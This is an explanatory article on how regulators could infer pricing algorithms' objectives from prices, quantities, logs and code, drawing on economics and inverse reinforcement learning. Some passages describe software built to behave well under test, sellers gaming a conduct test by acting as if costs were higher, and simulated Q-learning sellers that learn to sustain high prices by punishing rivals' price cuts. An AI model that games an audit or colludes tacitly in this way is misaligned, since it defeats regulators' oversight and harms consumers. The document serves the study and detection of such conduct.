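# How regulators could infer the objectives of pricing algorithms from market data

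## Pricing algorithms and what a regulator can observe

A pricing algorithm is a computer program that uses data on costs, demand or rivals' prices to set or recommend the price of a good or service. Airlines and hotels have used such programs for decades. *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) describes their spread since then to online and physical shops, event tickets, restaurants and rental housing. Competition authorities worry that some of this software keeps prices higher than competition would, but they can seldom examine it. An authority typically sees only a pattern in prices. For example, two sellers of similar goods raise their prices within days of each other, and the prices stay up. The authority must then work out what the two programs are doing. Each may be setting prices for its own seller's benefit alone after a rise in costs or demand, the two may be keeping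 prices up jointly, or someone may have entered the wrong minimum price.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) notes that economists have long found collusion hard to detect from market outcomes and that firms typically do not disclose their pricing software. Some kinds of pricing software are also much easier to understand from outside the firm than others.

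### Four kinds of pricing software

Much of the pricing software in use follows fixed rules chosen by a person. In 2018 data from a Dutch online marketplace, cited by Chen, more than 80% of products with three or more sellers had at least one seller using a simple repricing tool. On Amazon's marketplace, a seller can set a rule that undercuts the "Buy Box" price (the offer Amazon features on the product page) by a fixed amount until the seller wins the box or reaches a preset minimum. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) sorts such rules by whether they respond to a rival's price, the seller's own sales volume or the time of day. RepricerExpress, a commercial repricing service, has a "sleep mode" that returns prices to a preset maximum overnight to try to end price wars with other undercutting programs. If two sellers used this setting,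 an observer would see both prices jump at night with no change in cost or demand.

Learning algorithms work out their own pricing rules. In reinforcement learning, the type economists simulate most often, the program tries different prices, records the reward that follows (usually profit) and comes to favour the prices that earned the highest rewards. Its policy is the resulting rule for turning what it observes into a price. A policy is frozen once learning has stopped. Companies such as Feedvisor and WisePricer sell repricing software based on machine learning, though vendors usually don't disclose their methods. Chen finds little evidence that firms price with the more complex learning methods, and describes deep learning built for pricing as still uncommon in commercial practice. These methods may therefore be less common among firms than in the research literature.

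With shared revenue-management software, the worry is that rivals may pass information to each other through the supplier, more than that their programs may learn from each other in the market. Revenue management means forecasting demand for something that goes to waste if unsold, such as tonight's hotel room or next month's lease, and pricing it accordingly. A specialist company often sells one system to many competitors and may train it on their data, as the US developer RealPage did with data from landlords. In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority announced an investigation into whether three competing hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a third party, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

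Finally, a seller can hand pricing to an agent built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Chen attributes interest in these agents to the models being flexible and available off the shelf. The seller states the objective in a plain-language prompt, but how the model acts on it depends on training the seller had no part in.

### Objective, conduct and outcome

A question about what pricing software is "doing" can be about its objective, the conduct of the firms using it, or the outcome. An algorithm's objective is the quantity that its builders or users have it maximise, such as its owner's profit. Conduct is how a firm sets prices in relation to its rivals, particularly whose profits it takes into account. The two usual reference models of conduct are own-profit maximisation, in which each firm considers only its own profit, and joint-profit maximisation, in which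 the firms set prices as if they were a single firm. The outcome is the resulting prices, quantities and profits.

A pricing algorithm's conduct can differ from what its objective suggests. Calvano and colleagues programmed each simulated seller to maximise only its own profit, yet the sellers settled on high prices and maintained them by punishing price cuts.

Prices can also look coordinated when sellers set them independently. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, where demand is higher during the week and every hotel knows what day it is. Their prices rise together on Monday, although each hotel is still pricing for itself.

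A pricing algorithm's outcome can differ from its objective, as in what some researchers call "collusion by mistake". Revenue-management software that ignores competitors when it estimates demand can underestimate how readily customers leave. If rivals' prices happen to move with its own, customers have nowhere cheaper to go, so they appear insensitive to price in the data and the program raises the price further, though nobody intended this. Calvano and colleagues distinguish this from collusion proper, which for economists requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each firm an incentive to keep prices high. They add that firms would soon drop software that failed badly to optimise, so such failures should not concern antitrust authorities much. That may be right for large errors, but it assumes that the firm can detect them, and a firm getting unexpectedly high prices has little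 reason to look for a fault.

A regulator should also consider objectives other than profit. Software may maximise revenue without regard to costs. A landlord or hotel may aim for high occupancy. A seller trying to build market share may prioritise sales volume. Amazon's Buy Box encourages this because it accounts for 80–90% of sales on the platform, by Nazzini and Henderson's figures. A hard-coded price floor is strictly a constraint on the objective, but it sets the price whenever it binds. Two sellers who happen to choose the same floor will then post identical, unchanging prices, which look much like a cartel's from outside.

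### An example market with two benchmark prices

A small model market makes these distinctions exact. Calvano and colleagues used it as their baseline, and later studies have built on the same kind of demand. Two sellers offer products of quality 2, and each unit costs 1 to supply (the marginal cost). Customers buy one of the two products or choose the outside option of buying nothing, which has a value of 0. Demand is "logit", which means that each product gets a weight of e^((quality − price)/0.25), the outside option gets a weight of 1, and a seller's share of customers is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The smaller the substitution parameter, here 0.25, the more customers switch over a given difference in price.

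Suppose one seller raises its price slightly. It earns a little more from every customer who stays and loses its markup, price minus marginal cost, on every customer who leaves. Under logit demand, the fraction of its customers who leave, per unit of price increase, is (1 − s)/0.25, where s is the seller's own share. Gain and loss balance when

price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s).

Both sellers satisfy this condition when they charge about 1.47. Each is then maximising its own profit given the other's price, and economists call this competitive price the Nash-Bertrand price. Sellers who maximise joint profit lose nothing when a customer switches from one to the other, only when a customer buys from neither. The same formula then holds with s as the two sellers' combined share, which gives a price of about 1.93. Any price above 1.47 in this market is supra-competitive.

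| | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Share of customers, each seller | 47.1% | 36.5% |
| Customers who buy nothing | 5.7% | 27.0% |
| Profit of each seller, per potential customer | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The outside option matters more here than its value of 0 suggests. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), which analyses the same type of duopoly, shows that without an outside option the joint-profit price has no upper limit, because customers must buy from one seller or the other. The competitive price would be 1.50, almost the same as with the outside option.

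If one seller keeps its price at 1.93, the other earns the most by cutting its own to about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 and lowers its rival's to 0.20. The rival then has reason to cut its price too, and the process ends with both at 1.47. Prices that stay near 1.93 therefore need an explanation, whether an agreement, the prospect of retaliation or error.

High prices may also have an innocent explanation. If the marginal cost were 1.53 instead of 1, then 1.93 would be the competitive price. If both sellers maximised revenue, the formula would apply with a cost of zero, and they would charge about 0.50, half their marginal cost of 1. A regulator can infer a good deal from a price in this market, but only if it knows the marginal cost.

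### The ladder of access

How much a regulator can learn depends on the data it can obtain. Public prices are easy to collect but are generally the least informative. On Amazon, a simple query returns the current and past prices of any product. In a 2016 study of 1,641 best-selling Amazon products, which Nazzini and Henderson recount, researchers identified some 500 sellers as probable users of pricing software from how often their prices changed and how closely they tracked other sellers' prices. A regulator can therefore use prices to detect pricing software, but inferring the software's objective is much harder.

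A regulator can infer more from prices and quantities together than from prices alone. Quantities show how customers respond to price, and an economist can use that response to calculate the markup that each model of conduct would imply. Firms and platforms hold these data but do not usually publish them.

A regulator could next examine the algorithm's log of the prices it posted and the sales that followed. Hartline and colleagues propose a statistical test on such logs that requires neither the code nor the seller's true cost. They concede that a seller could charge high prices and still pass the test by acting as though its costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would have led to lower prices. In the example market, software could pass with high prices by behaving as if the cost were 1.53.

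A regulator with access to the program can test it by feeding in invented market conditions and recording the prices it sets. Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because there are too many possible inputs to cover, live conditions may differ from simulated ones, and a firm can design software to behave well under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

Code and documents are at the top of the ladder. Reading the code works well for simple rules. For a neural network, a learning program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights, a regulator can learn little from the source code about what the program will do. Inspection also requires expensive experts and can expose trade secrets. Documents such as contracts, settings and emails can show what people meant the software to do, which is direct evidence of the objective but only indirect evidence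 of conduct. Evidence higher on the ladder is therefore harder to obtain but not always more informative, and a regulator may be able to use a log of real sales to settle a question that it could not settle from the source code.

Authorities have mostly not used compulsory powers so far. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) found that many were giving priority to market studies, consultations and efforts to raise awareness. But some are starting to compel disclosure. On 28 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) ordered nine companies to provide detailed information on their pricing. According to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, they include Delta, Uber and Walmart, and have 45 days to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. The inquiry concerns personalized prices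 and gig workers' pay, not collusion, and the FTC has not accused any of the nine of breaking the law. However, it could ask for the same kinds of record in a collusion case.

### Why the law looks for agreement

Liability under competition law mostly does not depend on the seller's objective. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, and Article 101 of the EU treaty likewise applies to agreements and concerted practices. Tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, is generally lawful under both. The US Supreme Court called it "not in itself unlawful" in its 1993 *Brooke Group* decision.

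Courts have practical reasons to require evidence of an agreement. A court cannot observe a seller's intentions, and it has trouble telling tacit collusion from a firm's independent decision to take its rivals into account. It can establish that a meeting took place or a message was sent without knowing anybody's costs. A remedy for tacit collusion would also be hard to design. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote that tacitly collusive pricing was not desirable, but asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. US courts therefore require parallel prices "plus" evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

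This arrangement works less well when software that learns sets prices. According to Chen, algorithms separate the business decisions people make from the prices a firm charges. The managers of two firms may each have done nothing more than buy a program and tell it to maximise profit, in which case there is no message to find. The old rule also assumed that tacit collusion is delicate and survives mainly in stable markets with few sellers and simple products, because people can keep track of only so much, but software can easily track rivals across thousands of products. Still, the requirement of agreement has no obvious replacement. In *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine that a regulator with no threat or agreement to point to can hardly object that prices "feel wrong".

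EU law has one route that does not require an agreement. In guidelines on Article 102, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position, the European Commission (2026) states that several firms can be dominant together through tacit coordination alone. It says it has rarely enforced the article on that basis, but expects that algorithms may lead to more such findings. The route is narrow because dominance is itself lawful and the guidelines cover conduct that shuts out competitors, not high prices as such. Under the guidelines, the Commission must show that a credible deterrent to price cuts existed, but it need not show that any firm ever retaliated against one. With pricing software, that means establishing how each program would respond to a price cut that sellers may never have made.

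## What prices alone can and cannot reveal: the theory

A regulator can calculate the markup that a model of conduct implies and subtract it from the price to find the marginal cost the firm must have if the model is correct. Every model implies some marginal cost, so without independent knowledge of the true cost, a regulator can reject a model only when the implied cost is absurd, such as a negative number.

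### One price, two explanations

Suppose both sellers in the example market charge 1.925, the joint-profit price before rounding, and the regulator knows the demand formula exactly. If the sellers maximise joint profit, the markup is 0.925 and the cost must be 1. If each seller maximises its own profit, the pricing formula uses that seller's 36.5% share of customers instead of the combined share, so the markup is 0.394 and the cost must be about 1.53. Both explanations fit the prices and quantities perfectly, and more observations of the same market would not show which is correct.

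The regulator needs only a rough estimate of the cost to tell the two explanations apart. If suppliers' invoices showed that it was between 0.8 and 1.2, the regulator could rule out the second explanation. Without even a rough estimate, the regulator has to look at how prices respond when something in the market changes.

### Changes that rotate demand

*The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) showed that economists can estimate conduct from market data without observing costs. The method summarises conduct in a single number, the conduct parameter, which is 0 if firms take the price as given and 1 if they price like a monopolist. The price equals marginal cost plus the conduct parameter times the steepness of the demand curve times the quantity sold.

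Suppose two industries each face the demand curve price = 10 − quantity. One is a cartel with a constant marginal cost of 2. The other consists of price-taking firms whose marginal cost rises with output, as 2 + quantity. Both industries sell 4 units at a price of 6. If demand shifts up to price = 12 − quantity, both sell 5 units at a price of 7, so this parallel shift doesn't reveal which industry is the cartel.

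Suppose demand now rotates around the original point, to 8 − 0.5 × quantity. Customers would still buy 4 units at 6, but they are now more sensitive to price, perhaps because a substitute has appeared. The price-taking firms have no reason to change anything. The cartel now gains more from a lower price, so it sells 6 units at 5. The fall in price reveals the cartel's market power, although its costs have not changed and the regulator has never seen them.

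Economists have argued over how general this result is. In 1982 Lawrence Lau gave a condition under which market data cannot determine the conduct parameter, and economists took it as an extension of Bresnahan's result. Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, found Lau's condition incorrect and proved that a variable that rotates demand is necessary and sufficient to identify the conduct parameter. The 2024 version of their paper adds that recovering the whole model, including marginal cost, also requires data that identify the demand curve. Separately, Jeffrey Perloff and Edward Shen argued in 2012 that estimation must fail in the simple linear case. Matsumura and Otani (2023), in *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, found an error in that proof, and their simulations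 supported Bresnahan's result.

### Changes that move markups but not costs

Bresnahan's result covers a single uniform product. In 2014 Steven Berry and Philip Haile set out a more general condition that also covers differentiated products. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) explains it by writing each price as a markup plus a cost. The regulator needs an instrument, a variable that shifts markups but is unrelated to unobserved changes in cost. If the regulator's model of firm conduct is correct, the cost the regulator calculates from it will also be unrelated to the instrument. Possible instruments include the number of rival firms, their costs, the characteristics of their products and the make-up of the local population.

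Suppose a third, identical seller enters the example market. If all three sellers maximise their joint profit, the price rises to 2.000, because customers with more choice are less likely to buy nothing. If each seller maximised its own profit instead, the price would fall. A regulator that assumed own-profit maximisation would calculate a cost of 1.67 from the higher price, up from 1.53 before the entry. A new rival should not raise the existing sellers' costs, so the regulator can reject the own-profit model.

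| Change in the example market | Price if joint profit, cost 1 | Price if own profit, cost 1.53 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.925 | 1.925 |
| A third identical seller enters | 2.000 | 1.877 |
| Customers become more price-sensitive (parameter falls from 0.25 to 0.20) | 1.891 | 1.864 |
| A tax of 0.10 on each unit sold | 1.953 | 2.005 |

The tax changes the sellers' costs, so it is not an instrument in Berry and Haile's sense, but it helps because the regulator knows its size. Sellers maximising joint profit would pass on about a quarter of the tax, while sellers maximising their own profits would pass on about four-fifths.

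Instruments are less clean in practice. Firms tend to enter markets where costs are low, and such entry brings the ambiguity back. An instrument can also be too weak. If a chain charges one price across hundreds of towns, a change in one town hardly moves that price, so regulators can learn little about the chain's conduct from local events. Conduct tests based on Berry and Haile's condition, including those run on rental housing data, have the same weakness. When Duarte and colleagues compared five models of yogurt pricing, the markups alone ruled out only one, and some commonly used instruments had essentially no power to separate the others.

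No instrument can distinguish between some pricing rules. Duarte and colleagues give the example of firms whose markup is a fixed fraction of cost. A seller that charges 3 may have a cost of 2 and add 50%, or a cost of 1 and add 200%. Once observed costs are controlled for, such a markup varies only with the unobserved part of cost, and a valid instrument is uncorrelated with that part. Simple repricing software could easily follow such a rule. A tax of 0.10 would still distinguish the two cases if the software counted it as a cost, because the price would rise by 0.15 with the 50% markup and by 0.30 with the 200% markup.

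### Conduct that depends on history

A conduct parameter describes firms that respond to current conditions in the same way every period. Firms that collude tacitly behave differently because their prices depend on what rivals did earlier and on how rivals would respond to a price cut. *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power* (Corts, 1999) showed with algebra and simulations that the parameter can then severely misstate market power.

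The reason, according to Genesove and Mullin, is that the estimate reflects how much the markup responds to a change in demand, but economists read it as a measure of how high the markup is. In an extreme case, a cartel with a marginal cost of 2 holds its price at 5 regardless of demand, because a higher price in busy periods would tempt a member to undercut the others. An economist who sees that the price never responds to demand will estimate a conduct parameter of 0 and conclude that the firms are perfectly competitive and have a marginal cost of 5.

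According to Puller, if firms collude on a price somewhat below the monopoly price, the traditional estimate typically understates their market power. Economists have since derived a more general model that gives consistent estimates under efficient collusion too. But Corts's objection applies directly to pricing software of the kind that Calvano and colleagues simulated, which kept prices high by punishing price cuts.

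### Many rewards for one behaviour

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in a form that lets decisions depend on the past. A decision-maker observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state then changes. For pricing software, the state might be both sellers' last prices, the action the next price and the reward that period's profit. A discount factor sets how much next period's reward counts relative to this period's. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the search for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward, while inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an observed policy to the reward.

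Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. It assumes that the observed policy is optimal and, in the simplest case, that the observer knows the full policy and how actions change the state. For rewards that depend only on the state, Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the set of possible rewards as the solution to a finite list of linear inequalities. Each inequality requires that taking a different action once, then returning to the policy, does not raise the total expected reward.

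A reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, since any behaviour is optimal for a decision-maker indifferent to all outcomes. The same problem arises with several decision-makers. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) points out that zero payoffs make any set of strategies an equilibrium. Several equilibria can also generate the same history of play. The paper's method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than a standard forecasting model, but good forecasts do not show that the inferred payoffs are the true ones.

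Excluding the zero reward still leaves many other possible rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell, shows that a designer can add certain bonuses and penalties to a reward without changing the best policy. Suppose a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 earns a bonus of 9.5 whenever prices go from low to high, with a penalty of 0.5 in each period they stay high and 10 when they fall back. Starting from low prices, the discounted sum of the bonuses and penalties is zero whatever the seller does, so it behaves like a seller that receives only profit. The paper also proves that, apart from rescaling, no other change preserves the best policy in every environment. An investigator who found the bonus in the program's code might think it incriminating, although the bonus and penalties together don't change the best policy.

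### What dynamic choice data can identify

Economists reached similar conclusions independently while studying choices such as when to replace a bus engine. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and machine learning arrived at nearly the same equations. In both, the decision-maker is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. How often each action is chosen in a given state reveals how much better one action is than another in that state, but not how good any of them is.

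Suppose a seller chooses among 15 prices and remembers both sellers' last prices. It can be in 225 states, and the observer must find a reward for each price in each state, or 3,375 rewards in all. The observer can see from the data how often the seller chooses each price in each state. Those 15 frequencies must sum to one, so only 14 per state are independent, which gives 3,150 independent numbers. That is 225 fewer than the number of rewards, a shortfall of one for each state.

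Economists usually address this problem by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. For a seller, leaving the market is a natural anchor, because a seller that leaves earns nothing from then on. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction that used the reader's option to stop reading as the anchor. The data cannot confirm the assumed reward. If it is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but the estimated rewards will be wrong and the model's predictions may be too.

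van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour in this model when the discount factor is known. They are the ones that differ by bonuses and penalties like those in the example above. One member of the set is simply the logarithm of the frequency with which the decision-maker chooses each action. It fits any observed behaviour, though it only restates it. Even so, an observer can use it to calculate how much better one policy is than another by the decision-maker's own standards, without knowing the true reward.

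Prices alone also cannot separate the size of the reward from the amount of noise in the choices. A program that puts a large weight on profit but chooses erratically can set each price with the same frequency as one that puts a small weight on profit and chooses more steadily.

The discount factor is also unknown. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that choice data alone cannot determine both the rewards and the discount factor. To recover the rewards, an economist must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of the choice, and the payoff from one reference action.

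In pricing, patience can look like concern for a rival's profit. Suppose each seller in the example market expects any price cut to return both sellers permanently to the competitive price of 1.47. A seller that counts only its own profit will hold its price at 1.925 if its discount factor is above about 0.4. A seller that maximises joint profit and ignores the future will charge the same. A regulator could distinguish the two by watching how they respond to a rival's price cut, but only if a rival cuts its price.

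Data from changed conditions can narrow the possibilities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study decision-makers whose choices include this kind of randomness. Rawat and Rust report their result that observing the same decision-maker in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains in general terms why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. For a pricing program, the second environment might be another city with different rivals, provided the firm used the same objective in both. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2020 result by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that the data can identify the discount factor under certain restrictions on rewards, if the decision-maker's expectations are accurate. A natural restriction is that some event affects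 future profits but not current ones. For example, a patient seller may respond to an announced tax rise before it takes effect, while a seller that ignores the future will not.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the regulator wants to do. Any reward that fits the data is enough to predict behaviour in an unchanged market. Researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But rewards that fit equally well can give different predictions after a merger or the arrival of a new rival. Rawat and Rust describe a robotics experiment in which researchers trained two simulated four-legged robots by different methods, then disabled two legs. The first robot failed completely because its learned reward was tied to its original body, while the second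 had learned a reward that carried over and developed a new way to crawl. The guarantee for the second method holds only if the reward does not depend on the action taken, but a seller's profit depends directly on the price it chooses.

A regulator can also test whether a seller is maximising any fixed objective at all. Krishnamurthy's test uses Sydney Afriat's theorem from consumer economics. The observer changes the constraints on an agent and records its choices. For example, if a consumer buys A when they could afford B, and later buys B when A is cheaper, no fixed objective under which more is always better can explain both choices. If the choices are consistent, the observer gets a set of possible objectives rather than one. Krishnamurthy developed the approach to identify the goals of an adversary's radar. His methods can also detect whether several radars are coordinating, or help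 a radar hide its objective. To apply the test to a seller, a regulator would have to know the seller's constraints, above all the demand for its products.

### Separating the objective from competence

These methods assume that the decision-maker pursues its objective well, or departs from it only in a specified random way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward and a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, not the reward or planner that produced it.

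Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can follow the policy whatever the reward is. The theorem holds even if the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation cannot help. Watching a rational agent in new environments removes much of the ambiguity about its reward, but it does not necessarily remove the ambiguity this theorem describes.

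Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Among the simplest descriptions of a human's behaviour are three empty ones:

- an agent that is indifferent to everything and follows the policy anyway;
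- an agent whose only reward is for following the policy;
- an agent that dislikes following the policy and always does what it dislikes most.

A reasonable description, with realistic goals and realistic biases, is longer than any of these. Its exact opposite, in which the agent has the reverse goals and pursues them perversely, is about as long as the reasonable description. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and the paper assumes that a "reasonable" language exists. The paper concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the agent's goals or rationality that do not come from observation.

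For pricing software, some such assumptions are easy to defend, for example that a retailer's program is not trying to lose money and failing. Ordinary mistakes, such as the "collusion by mistake" described earlier, are harder to rule out. At a price of 1.925 in the example market, a seller that raises its price by 0.01 while its rival's price stays fixed loses about 2.5% of its customers. If the rival's price had always moved with its own, the seller's data would show a loss of only about 1.1%. A program that mistook this figure for the effect of its own price, and maximised its own profit with a cost of 1, would charge exactly 1.925. Prices and quantities at that point are therefore consistent with joint-profit maximisation, with own-profit maximisation at a higher cost, and with own-profit maximisation based on a bad estimate of demand.

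An experiment could separate the last explanation from the first. If the seller varied its price while its rival's stayed fixed, a program maximising its own profit would correct its mistaken demand estimates and cut the price. Given the same data, a program maximising joint profit would keep the price unchanged. A regulator that could obtain the demand estimates could also check them for the mistake directly.

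### Software that is still learning

A learning algorithm often charges less profitable prices on purpose, because it has to try them to find out which prices earn the most. Rawat and Rust explain this for Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The estimates are guaranteed to become correct only if the program keeps trying every action in every state. As long as it does so at a constant rate, the policy it follows is necessarily worse than the one it is trying to learn. Its prices then reflect a mix of its objective, its exploration and the errors in its current estimates.

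An observer who mistakes a pricing program's exploration for preference will draw the wrong conclusions about its objective. Suppose a program with 15 possible prices charges the one it currently rates best 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 14 at random. Each of those appears in about 0.7% of periods, whether it would cost the seller a penny or most of its profit. The standard economic model assumes that more valuable choices are made more often, so it would imply that all 14 are equally bad. Random prices are still useful for estimating demand, because they are unrelated to costs, and a regulator can use those estimates to calculate markups.

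Even a complete record of the learning process may not reveal what the reward was. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One receives extra bonuses and penalties of a kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. The other instead starts with higher or lower estimates for certain states. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A program that keeps trying high prices early on may therefore have a bonus for them in its reward, or may just have started with optimistic estimates of what they would earn.

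The standard methods assume that the odds of moving from one market state to another stay fixed, but a rival that is also learning changes those odds. A regulator could wait for both sellers' programs to settle, but they may never do so if costs and demand keep shifting. Regret-based methods start from how much better a seller could have done and do not need to assume that its prices were optimal.

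Researchers have also tried to infer an agent's reward from how it learns. Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm that estimates the reward while the agent is still improving its strategy, and can track a reward that changes over time. The observer needs to see the agent's actions and its noisy estimates of how changing its strategy would affect its reward. A regulator normally sees only the prices. It could calculate those estimates from successive price changes if it knew that the software adjusted its price in proportion to them, and knew the proportion, but prices alone do not reveal either fact.

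## Simulated sellers whose objective is known

In a simulation, the researcher writes each seller's objective and can read the seller's whole policy once it has stopped learning. The researcher can then work out what someone who saw only the prices would conclude, and whether they would be right. Most of these experiments use Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it is popular among computer scientists and has only a few settings, each with a clear economic meaning.

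### How a Q-learning seller sets its price

A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a state, usually the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period, and each column is a price the seller could charge now. An entry estimates the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges that price now and the best-rated price in every later period. In each period the program does the following:

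1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row or, some of the time, a random price.
3. It records its own profit and the rival's new price, which determine the next row.
4. It revises the one entry it has just used.

The revision follows the formula

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next row),

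where α is the learning rate and δ the discount factor.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and both sellers in the example market charged 1.93 last period. One program's estimates for staying at 1.93 and for cutting to 1.66 are both 6.00. If both sellers stay at 1.93, the program earns 0.34 and returns to the same row, so the estimate for staying rises to 6.006. If the program cuts, it earns 0.41, but the highest estimate in the next row may be only 5.80 if the rival has tended to respond to cuts by cutting its own price. The estimate for cutting would then fall to 5.988. The estimate for staying is now higher than the estimate for cutting, even though the formula includes only the program's own profit.

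The share of random prices shrinks over time. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the program chooses every price at random at first, 37% of prices after 250,000 periods, and about 2% after a million. Q-learning may not find the best policy because the rival is also learning, so researchers have to check afterwards whether each program has settled on a policy and whether it is doing as well as it can against the other.

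### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues placed two such programs in the example market, with 15 possible prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each program's reward was its own profit. The programs could not communicate and had no information about demand. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as settled when neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, sessions took about 850,000 periods to settle.

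They measured the result with a collusion index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-profit maximum − competitive profit).

The index averaged between 70% and 90% across the settings. In the setting studied most closely, it was 85%, which means a profit of about 0.32 per potential customer, close to the maximum of 0.34. An index slightly above zero means little, because the 15 available prices do not include the competitive price of 1.47, and sellers charging the nearest price above it score about 12%.

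The researchers then removed the conditions needed for collusion. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and they ended close to the competitive price. Programs that gave little weight to the future did too, with an index of 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. The patient programs with high prices came close to maximizing their own profits. In about half the sessions, each charged the most profitable prices available against the other's policy, and the average shortfall in profit was 0.2%.

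The index fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Random entry and exit by one seller weakened collusion the most, lowering the index below 60% and making undercutting profitable in a sizable share of cases. Conduct tests often use the entry of a rival as an instrument, so regulators may have their best data in markets where this kind of collusion is weakest.

### The forced price cut

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies again.

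In sessions where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The seller forced to cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profit. Across all starting prices, more than 95% of forced cuts were unprofitable.

After the researchers forced a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next period before raising them again. Prices that were simply drifting back to their earlier level would not be expected to fall further first, so Calvano and colleagues interpret the drop as punishment. Punishments tended to be harsher in settings with a higher collusion index (the correlation was 0.76). They were milder than those in many economic models, in which a single price cut ends cooperation permanently.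 Programs that experiment with prices would set off such a permanent price war by accident, and the researchers never observed one.

### High prices without punishment

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) reports high prices from simulated pricing programs that could not punish a rival for undercutting them, because they remember no past prices and give no weight to future profit. The two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and pay at most 10, so 10 is the monopoly price. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, since prices move in steps of about 0.1.

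In one version, each program revised only its estimate for the price it had just charged, as in the formula above. The median final price over 100 runs was 8.34. In another version, each program also calculated what every other price would have earned that period and revised all its estimates. Every run ended at a price of 2.13. The objective was current profit in both versions, and only the learning method differed.

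The first version gets stuck because of how it explores. Its estimates all start above any profit it could earn, so each trial lowers an estimate and the program moves on to another price. If it tries a price while the rival is cheaper, it earns nothing, and the estimate for that price stays low. Eventually both programs charge the same high price, split the customers and earn more than their estimates for any other price, so neither tries anything else. At a price of 8.34, each earns about 3.2, although undercutting the other by one step would earn about 6.2.

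*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), a longer paper, also simulates sellers that could use last period's prices and take future profits into account. In these simulations, even programs that revised every estimate charged well above the competitive price, though still much less than the other programs.

| Median final price (cost 2, monopoly price 10) | Revises only the price charged | Revises every price |
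|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, no memory, current profit only | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Two sellers, memory, discount factor 0.95 | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| Three sellers, memory, discount factor 0.95 | 9.17 | 3.34 |

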